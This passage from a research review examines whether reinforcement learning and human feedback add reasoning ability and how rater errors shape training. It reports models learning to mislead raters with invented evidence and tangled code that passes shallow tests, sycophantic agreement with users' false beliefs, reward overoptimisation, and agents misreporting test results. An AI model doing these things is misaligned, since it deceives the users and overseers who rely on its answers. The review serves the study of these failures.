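Only experiments can show whether real networks behave this way. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch, so they knew what the training text contained. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the models also scored higher on harder competition mathematics. This is the kind of transfer that the arithmetic requires, but the higher scores could also come from better use of skills the models already had.

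Cai and colleagues trained models in three rounds. In each round, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems, ten that the model had solved only after more than 32 tries and ten that it had failed to solve at all. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning on problems selected for their difficulty. Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 ended an average of 9.8 percentage points above the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the method added both repeated rounds and a small number of worked solutions from outside the model.

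### Many tries at the same problem

Yue and colleagues ran the best-known test of the sampling version of the argument. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, allowing up to 1,024 tries per problem on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one try, but as the number of tries grew, the starting models caught up and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 tries.

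The table follows the 7-billion-parameter model during the run on 2,000 problems. The new problems are 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
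| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes existing solutions more frequent while reducing the range of problems a model can solve. The table strongly supports the first claim. In the first 150 steps, success with one try (pass@1) more than doubled on new problems, while pass@256 hardly moved. Most of the reduction came later, when pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only three on new ones. By then the model had seen each training problem many times, so part of the reduction may result from training too long on too few problems.

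It is also less surprising that pass@256 did not rise, given that the run drew about 230 answers per problem. Training that draws no more answers per problem than the test will seldom find solutions that the test would have missed, unless it improves skills that carry over between problems.

The researchers also listed which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, the starting model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a sample of programming problems, the counts were 23 and 20, but one of the 20 was a problem that the starting model had never solved. A single problem could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence of a new ability. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that trained models across a range of types solved some problems that their starting models never had, but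 never solved a larger number that their starting models had.

Lucky guesses complicate these counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing blindly 1,024 times would hit the right answer to about 64% of the problems. A model whose answers vary more gets more problems right by luck, which favours the starting model. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the starting model could occasionally answer without any working, and the pattern remained in the 18 that were left. They then read the correct answers to the hardest of these. The starting model had sound working for at least five of the seven it answered correctly, and the trained model for four of six. These numbers are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole result. The results on programming were similar, and programs are harder to get right by luck because they have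 to pass every test.

Another piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They measured the starting model's perplexity on the trained model's answers to two AIME problems, which reflects how predictable the tokens in each answer are on average. The answers were about as predictable as the starting model's own more typical ones, so they inferred that it could already have written them. But an average can hide a few very improbable tokens. Suppose ten tokens in a thousand-token answer each have a probability of one in a thousand instead of being certain. Perplexity rises by only 7%, while the probability of the whole answer falls by a factor of 10^30.

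Zhao and colleagues could trace what reinforcement learning amplified because they had pretrained their small models on three collections of worked solutions, two written as computer code and one in ordinary language, each with a recognisable format. Reinforcement learning soon led the models to write almost entirely in one format, and accuracy with one try rose most during this switch. In the main run, pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, but it converged on the second, which was more accurate. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the model converged on that one instead and ended up less accurate. Reinforcement learning seems to have selected among formats the models had learned in pretraining, though it didn't always select the most accurate one.

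*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a subtler change than the selection of a format. It compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version trained on mathematics problems. Training raised success on 120 AIME problems from 10.3% to 19.8% with one try. With 256 tries, the two models scored almost the same, at 61.6% and 61.4%. Taken alone, these figures repeat what Yue and colleagues found.

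The researchers then tried to reproduce the gain without training. Giving more probability to the base model's most probable answers did not consistently improve its performance on AIME, so the gain is more than a sharpening of its existing probabilities. Next, they had the base model generate text, but inserted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These insertions made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. The trained model also habitually writes "Wait", but inserting that word by a fixed rule made the base model perform much worse, because it helps only in the right places.

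With 256 tries, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the trained model. It also solved more than the base model, but that difference could be due to chance. Apparently, training had taught the model useful choices, but the trained model's narrower range of answers hid some of their value. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove training created reasoning paths the base model lacked, because no finite number of tries can reveal every path a model might take.

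### Problems just beyond the starting model

Most of these tests used competition mathematics and programming, which pretraining text covers heavily. Other researchers looked for new ability on problems where the base model had more left to learn. ProRL (2025) ran reinforcement learning for longer than usual and reported gains on artificial reasoning tasks that the base model did poorly on.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tried to explain why the results conflict. They generated word problems from diagrams showing which quantities depend on which others, so they could set the exact number of arithmetic operations in each problem. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on problems of two to ten operations. They then ran reinforcement learning separately on four ranges of difficulty and tested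 every model on problems of up to 20 operations. A solution counted only if its final answer was correct and its intermediate steps matched the diagram, which largely keeps lucky guesses from counting.

On problems of two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, because the starting model could already solve nearly all of them in 128 tries. On longer problems, training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It improved even on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model almost never solved and this training didn't include. Training on problems of 17 to 20 operations worked less well, as one would expect if most groups of answers contained no success to learn from. The productive range was problems that the model usually failed but sometimes solved, which the researchers call the "edge of competence".

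These results are the best evidence against the sampling version of the ceiling argument. The model learned from problems slightly too hard for it and then solved problems that it could not practically have solved before. This would count as creating a capability under Li and Liu's standard, which is based on what a model can produce within a finite budget. The strict corollary is still true, since the starting model gave those solutions some tiny probability, but it no longer predicts anything a developer would care about.

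A second experiment in the same study tested how much the new ability depended on pretraining. The researchers changed the setting of the problems, for instance from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, while keeping the arithmetic the same. When the second setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning could not transfer the skill to it. When it made up 1%, all of it simple two-operation problems, the trained model could solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning combined simple skills into longer solutions, but the model had to have learned those skills in pretraining. A model of this size trained on artificial problems is also very different from a chat model, whose pretraining nobody can inspect as completely.

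Chess allows an even closer look because each position has a limited number of legal moves, and researchers can estimate the probability that a model plays each one. For *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

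On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, which the researchers call tail discovery. In one example, the pretrained model had put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move. After fine-tuning, the correct move was still unlikely, but over 750 steps of reinforcement learning it became the model's first choice. On other hard puzzles, the correct move stayed out of the top three while the model's favourite wrong move became more likely. This can happen even with a perfectly accurate check, so rater error may not fully explain the same effect when it occurs with human feedback.

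Shen and colleagues overstate how rare the discovered moves were when they describe them as nearly absent before training. A move with a 4% chance will appear at least once in 16 tries almost half the time. But puzzles usually need several moves. If the correct move had a 4% chance at each of four turns, the whole solution would have a probability of about one in 400,000, and raising each chance to 50% would make it one in 16. In the study, however, pass@16 on whole puzzles rose clearly for the smallest model tested this way but stayed nearly flat for the larger ones, because training also reinforced wrong moves, which offset the discoveries.

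What the model learned in pretraining also limited its progress. Models that predicted human games better before reinforcement learning scored higher after it, but even after this training, models rarely found long continuations. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) cites an earlier chess model that reasoned in words and levelled off well below expert strength. The researchers who trained it blamed gaps in its pretrained understanding of chess. In the newer work, accuracy also levelled off, although reinforcement learning reduced illegal moves and stopped the model from announcing nonexistent checkmates.

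### From automatic checks to human preferences

All these experiments rewarded answers that passed an automatic check, so they are only indirect evidence about human feedback. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that the two kinds of training can use the same algorithm and differ mainly in what the reward means. The limits that come from sampling should therefore apply to human feedback too, because a rater can't prefer a solution that the policy never writes. The benefits of shared parameters should also carry over, since comparisons on easy problems could improve skills that hard problems also need. If raters reliably chose correct answers over wrong ones, there would be no obvious reason for human feedback to work less well than an automatic check on problems at the edge of the model's competence.

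Pan and colleagues nevertheless consider RLHF ill-suited to rigorous reasoning. Their judgement concerns the usual aims of human feedback, such as helpfulness, and doesn't follow from the algorithm itself. The pass@k results also don't show that training on human preferences would narrow a model's range to the same degree, although Zhao and colleagues cite earlier reports of reduced variety after RLHF.

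Human feedback might even help where a check can't. When all eight answers to a problem are wrong, a check gives them the same reward, which provides no signal for training. A reward model will usually score them differently. If it gives the highest score to a bakery solution that correctly finds the 60 remaining rolls and goes wrong only at the end, it rewards progress, and later rounds may reach $36. Hopper learned its backflip this way, from comparisons between clips that were all failures at first. But if the reward model gives the highest score to the neatest solution that ends in $72, training will reinforce a mistake that a check would only have left uncorrected.

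The sampling argument applies when the policy writes the answers that raters compare. In DPO, however, the preferred answer often comes from another model and may be a solution that the policy would never have sampled. Training then resembles distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its own base model at every number of tries. Distillation may also explain some of the increase in pass@k that Ettinger and colleagues reported after DPO on Olmo 3, because the preferred answers came from a larger model. People can also supply outside solutions by writing demonstrations, but not by choosing between two of the policy's own attempts.

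Errors in human judgement do the most harm on problems the model can barely solve, because correct answers to them are rare. Suppose 10 of a model's 1,000 answers to a hard problem are correct, and raters judge correctness accurately 95% of the time. They will approve nine or ten correct answers and about 50 wrong ones. If the model learns to write only the approved answers, about 16% of its new answers will be correct, up from 1%. If the raters' errors are random, a second round of the same filtering raises the figure to about 78%. If the same wrong answers fool the raters every time, it stays at about 16% no matter how many rounds follow.

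## What raters reward when they cannot tell right from wrong

Mistakes that raters share don't average out. How much human feedback can improve reasoning therefore depends on why raters approve wrong answers and whether training leads the model to produce answers that fool them.

### Correct and judged correct

Human feedback rewards an answer only for being judged correct. Raters judge an answer correct if it passes whatever check they actually make, even if it would fail a complete check and is therefore wrong.

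Raters nearly always judge the bakery problem correctly, because anyone with a calculator can redo its five steps in a minute. They are less reliable on harder tasks, which take longer to check fully while the rater's time and knowledge stay the same. A rater who can check ten steps can check the whole bakery solution, but if a 40-step solution contains one mistake, that rater has only a one-in-four chance of checking the faulty step. Better models also make fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones left for raters to find are subtle.

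A rater may approve a wrong answer for lack of expertise, like the rater without medical training who misses a dose ten times too high. A rater who knows the subject well may make the same mistake for lack of time. Raters also may not see everything the model did. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object fooled people because of the camera's position, and a coding agent can report that its program passed every test without showing the log. These problems need different remedies, because extra time won't help a rater who can't follow a proof, and neither time nor expertise will help a rater assess a test run that nobody recorded.

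### What a single score leaves out

A single overall score for an answer doesn't show which of its qualities mattered to the rater. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in models' answers, and a separate group to score the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most. Getting facts wrong or misstating material in the prompt also lowered it, but by much less.

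When the researchers slipped in an answer to a different question, the crowdworkers scored it below its rival more than 97% of the time, so they were not careless. They agreed least about factual errors, which take effort to check, and most about refusals, which anyone can see at a glance. This suggests that the effort of checking was the problem. They also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the question. A bad first impression seems to have lowered their ratings of qualities they had not checked.

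In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models sound either authoritative or hesitant, and the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each kind of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in authoritative answers. They marked more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

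The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their own marks are an imperfect standard. Their evidence that training passes the bias on to models is weak. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good, but it differed from them in many other ways. The finding about raters is stronger, and it gives a concrete reason why raters could favor polish over correctness, as in the three-answer bakery example.

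A reward model can disagree with the raters whose choices it was trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model trained on about 160,000 comparisons released by Anthropic, and found that it contradicted the human choice in 26% of them. Some of those human choices may have been poor. GPT-4 Turbo, used as an independent judge, sided with the human in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with the human both before and after training on this data, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed both times. Training on the comparisons also reduced the bonus for eloquence from 1.40 points to 0.81, while harmlessness went from lowering an answer's score by 0.85 points to raising it by 2.09. Preference data can therefore shift a reward model away from style when raters have a clearer basis for choosing.

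### Raters who disagree with themselves

Averaging over many raters helps only if each has a judgement to average. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have none. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, one person scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In that exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical material differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the material gave the rater no real basis for a preference.

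In the main analysis, 20% of PRISM pairs have a gap of 15 points or more. The share is 55% in an appendix that uses a much larger pool of pairs.

The best-known result from Ghafouri and colleagues comes from *PluriHarms*, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the same request in different words. The team reports that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

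Inconsistency alone probably doesn't explain all these flips, because close verdicts can flip whenever the panel changes. In simulations with panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when the researchers kept only the more consistent half of the raters, but 11 changed when they kept only the less consistent half. The abstract also reports that the filter moved average ratings by over 13 points, but that figure is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only half as much.

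The inconsistency measure also has a weakness. It compares the spread of a rater's scores within one theme, such as privacy, with the spread across randomly chosen prompts, so a rater who draws sharp distinctions between mild and serious privacy questions would look inconsistent.

These results concern values more than correctness. The raters in *PluriHarms* (2026) were all based in the United States, and they judged prompts without seeing a model's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. A maths problem has a right answer whether or not the rater has an opinion. But a rater who can't follow a proof is in much the same position as the person who scored "Hello", having to give a number with nothing to base it on.

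Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving raters a "cannot judge" option and suggest showing each rater some items twice. Repeating 5% of the items adds about 5% to the cost. Outsiders can rarely run this consistency check on existing data because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, the available datasets often lack reliable records of who made each choice. The check also misses raters who make the same mistake every time.

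### Wrong answers that became more convincing

If raters miss certain errors, training might teach a model to make those errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers.

In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage but had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (some 3,800 words) and would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. In APPS, a set of programming problems, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

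The researchers trained the QuALITY model twice, once with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments and once with another based on general chat preferences. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. Instead, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because their raters tended to write only two or three simple tests.

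| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Rater error, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings, so the rise in approval was almost entirely undeserved, as the appearance reading predicts. In the first setting, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

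After training, the models' wrong answers were harder to catch. On QuALITY, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but afterward the inventions were more relevant and the arguments became internally consistent. On APPS, the trained model's wrong programs passed all the tests that raters wrote, and were tangled and harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full test set and the earlier model's passed 58%, but only the earlier model's program failed the rater's first test. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

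Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this work, but found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training on QuALITY, the software cut each passage to about 480 tokens, and in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The policy could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have identified a correct answer anyway. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

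The critics then corrected one of the three settings, the one with general chat preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original it had stayed near 50%.

This result seriously weakens the QuALITY findings, but it doesn't show that cutting the text caused all of them. When Chandna and colleagues cut the text again while keeping their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but something else, perhaps the older model, must have contributed to the decline in accuracy. The critics therefore go too far when they blame the cuts entirely. They also did not repeat the tests with human raters.

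A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Some raters are hurried, but a rater with three minutes can still look up a quotation, which a reward model without the passage cannot do. The original paper also presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention these restrictions.

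The programming result holds up best to criticism. The software cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be surprised if this explained most of the effect. The study is still small, with ten raters, and its reward imitated human checks as a stand-in for human feedback. It supports the claim that if the reward comes from a shallow check, training can produce wrong answers that pass the same check when people make it. The corrected QuALITY run supports the related claim that a better check favors correct answers, because being right became a good way to score highly once the reward model could compare an argument with the passage.

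### Agreeing with the user

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. The clearest case involved sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's view even when it is wrong. If a user writes that the bakery takes in $72 and asks whether that's right, a sycophantic model agrees, although it might have answered $36 if asked neutrally.

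On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but users liked it in trials, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that this persuaded OpenAI to release it.

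The episode is good evidence that training on approval can make a real product worse, since the company withdrew the result. It is weaker evidence about paid raters, because the clicks came from the people the model was flattering.

Paid raters show a milder bias. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) described pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but the reward also favoured truthful answers when other things were equal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analysed three collections of preference data, taking account of whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often arose where agreement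 was appropriate.

Even a modest bias can grow in training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the formula for the optimal policy to show that training makes agreement with a false belief more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(reward/β) than correcting ones. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one, and β is 1, a model that agreed 20% of the time before training agrees 40% of the time afterward. A model that agreed 1% of the time rises to only 2.7%, so a model that already reliably corrects the false belief has some protection.

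Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without producing this effect. When training moves the policy only slightly, the result under the Bradley-Terry model depends on the average log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that raters choose the agreeing answer. Suppose raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, which gives log-odds of 0.20. In the tenth, the user's mistake is glaring and raters choose the correction 95% of the time, which gives −2.94. The average is about −0.11, so the reward favours correction overall. Strong preferences for correcting glaring mistakes can thus outweigh many mild preferences for agreement, but not on problems where no mistake looks glaring to raters.

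Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, increasing the number of samples made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, where the corrections scored higher.

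The same researchers conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, since that person may share the mistake. This conjecture would fit the GPT-4o episode, where users rated answers to their own messages, and it suggests that developers should have someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers.

Measured rates of sycophancy in finished models can be high. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test of seven model families in which models agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average when users simply stated their opinion, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates don't isolate the effect of RLHF, and a model may sometimes agree because it hasn't learned the correct answer either. But the same paper cites evidence that models override facts they have learned, late in processing,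 to agree with the user. In those cases the model can still answer correctly, but training has made it less likely to do so.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Sycophancy can raise a policy's score without making its answers better. It is one form of overoptimisation, in which a policy is trained so far against a reward model that its score keeps rising while real quality falls. Measuring this with human raters would be expensive, because each stage of training measured would need many new judgements.

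Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked how the gold score changed.

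They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The curves that fitted the gold score were

best-of-n: R = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d),

where R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. (This β is unrelated to the price of the KL penalty.)

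For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d is 2.43. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen here for illustration, the gold score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.2 × 2.43), or about 1.25. The table repeats the calculation for other values of n and for a worse reward model with β = 0.35.

| Answers sampled (n) | d | Gold score, β = 0.2 | Gold score, β = 0.35 |
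|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.34 |

Quality peaks at about 1,400 samples with the better reward model and then declines slightly. With the worse one, it peaks at about 20 samples, and by 60,000 the selected answer is worse than one picked at random. With reinforcement learning, quality also rises and then falls, peaking where log d = α/β − 1.

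Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they tolerated more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes, the experiments did not yield an explicit law for the amount of preference data, so a developer can't use them to calculate how many comparisons a project needs.

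A KL penalty did not improve the best trade-off between gold score and distance from the starting policy. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes looks more promising, because the reward model is then trained on the kinds of answer the policy has started to write. If the coefficients stay constant from round to round, dividing the same distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final score.

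Methods without a separate reward model also have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

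These curves measure how far a reward model departs from its judge. In Gao and colleagues' experiment the judge is right by definition, but human judges make the mistakes described above. The gold score therefore corresponds to what raters would approve rather than what is correct, and correctness could start to fall while the gold score is still rising. A developer who guards against overoptimisation by asking raters to check the latest answers will notice when the policy exploits the reward model's errors, but may miss it when the answers also mislead the raters. Concern about such reward hacking was one reason DeepSeek relied mainly on automatic checks to train R1's reasoning.

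### Critiques written by models

The main reply to these findings is that a model can help raters by reading an answer first and pointing out possible errors. The rater then only has to decide whether each error is real. Confirming that step 31 of a 40-step solution divides by the wrong number is much easier than finding that mistake unaided.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It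 also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless.

The critic sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a rater to reject good code. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. This suggests that raters can filter out at least some bad objections.

A critic's false alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose a critic objects to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, it raises 30 sound objections and 10 false ones. If only 5 are wrong, it raises 3 sound objections and 19 false ones. A rater who can't tell sound objections from false ones would then do more harm than good by following the critic, and telling them apart takes some of the expertise the critic was meant to replace.

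Critiques help most when raters lack time and less when raters lack expertise, and critiques can't reveal a missing log unless the critic has access to it. A critic built from the same model as the policy may also share its blind spots. Wen and colleagues point out that few studies of assistance have, like that of Saunders and colleagues, tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity instead of its answer. It spotted flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write them, but it did little better than chance on programs from the team's own RLHF model.

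A critic trained on human preferences could itself learn to write convincing objections instead of sound ones. McAleese and colleagues reduced this risk by having contractors insert bugs into code and record each bug's location, so the people comparing critiques knew at least one error that a good critique should mention.

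## How much reasoning preference data can teach

Even with unlimited time and help from a perfect critic, a rater would tell the model only which of two answers is better. That choice carries at most one bit of information, which limits how much a model can learn from human choices alone.

### The information in a comparison

A bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. A comparison between two answers has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit, and less if the result was predictable.

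Mistakes lower the figure further. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Suppose one answer in each pair is really better, and each contractor independently picks it with probability q. Two contractors then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and setting this to 0.726 gives a q of about 0.84. The information that one label carries about which answer is better is

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

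or about 0.36 bits. Korbak and colleagues put agreement between raters in the 2020 summarisation work at 68%. By the same calculation, each of those raters was right 80% of the time and a label carried 0.28 bits. If raters share mistakes, the true figures are lower still.

Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank four to nine answers per prompt instead of comparing two. Four answers can be ordered in 24 ways and nine in 362,880, so a ranking carries at most 4.6 bits (log₂ 24) or 18.5 bits (log₂ 362,880). That is less than one bit per pair, with 6 pairs among four answers and 36 among nine, because a contractor who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Across all 33,000 prompts, the rankings carry at most 19 kilobytes if each covered four answers and 76 kilobytes if each covered nine. The largest InstructGPT model has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes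 at two bytes each.

This ceiling applies only to the contractors' choices. The model also learned from their written demonstrations, each of which can carry much more information. If a language model encodes ordinary text at roughly two bits per token, a 100-token solution to the bakery problem takes 200 bits, as much as about 560 comparisons at 0.36 bits each.

Seventy-six kilobytes is probably too little information to teach a model a general skill at multi-step problems from scratch. If a model reasons well after training on choices between its own answers, it must already have had most of what it needed.

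### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had already made that claim about post-training in general. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while later training teaches it which style and format to use with people.

To test it, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on only 1,000 prompts with good answers. Three quarters of these came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They used no preference data or reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers then compared the model's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. In 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, they judged the model's answer at least as good. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

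The result shows that a strong base model needs few examples to learn to write answers people like. It is much weaker evidence about capabilities, because most of the test prompts were everyday requests and the evaluation measured preference.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with known answers instead. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to GSM8K word problems. On new GSM8K problems, the first copy got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems, it preferred the first copy's 84.4% of the time and the second copy's 0.24%. The judge was a model and not a person, but the result shows that answers can look better to a judge and still be wrong more often. A developer who used those preferences as a reward would have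 favoured the less accurate copy.

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of worked solutions. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full set of about 7,500. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Their evidence refutes the idea that a handful of examples brings out everything a model can do, but it doesn't show that the later examples taught a new ability, because they measured accuracy and not pass@k. The Olmo 3 base model could already solve nearly all GSM8K problems within 16 tries, so extra examples may mostly make such a model more reliable.

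Lambert has long favoured the elicitation theory but objects to the word "superficial". In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he points out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can get a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on many other reasoning tests, a change in behaviour as well as style.

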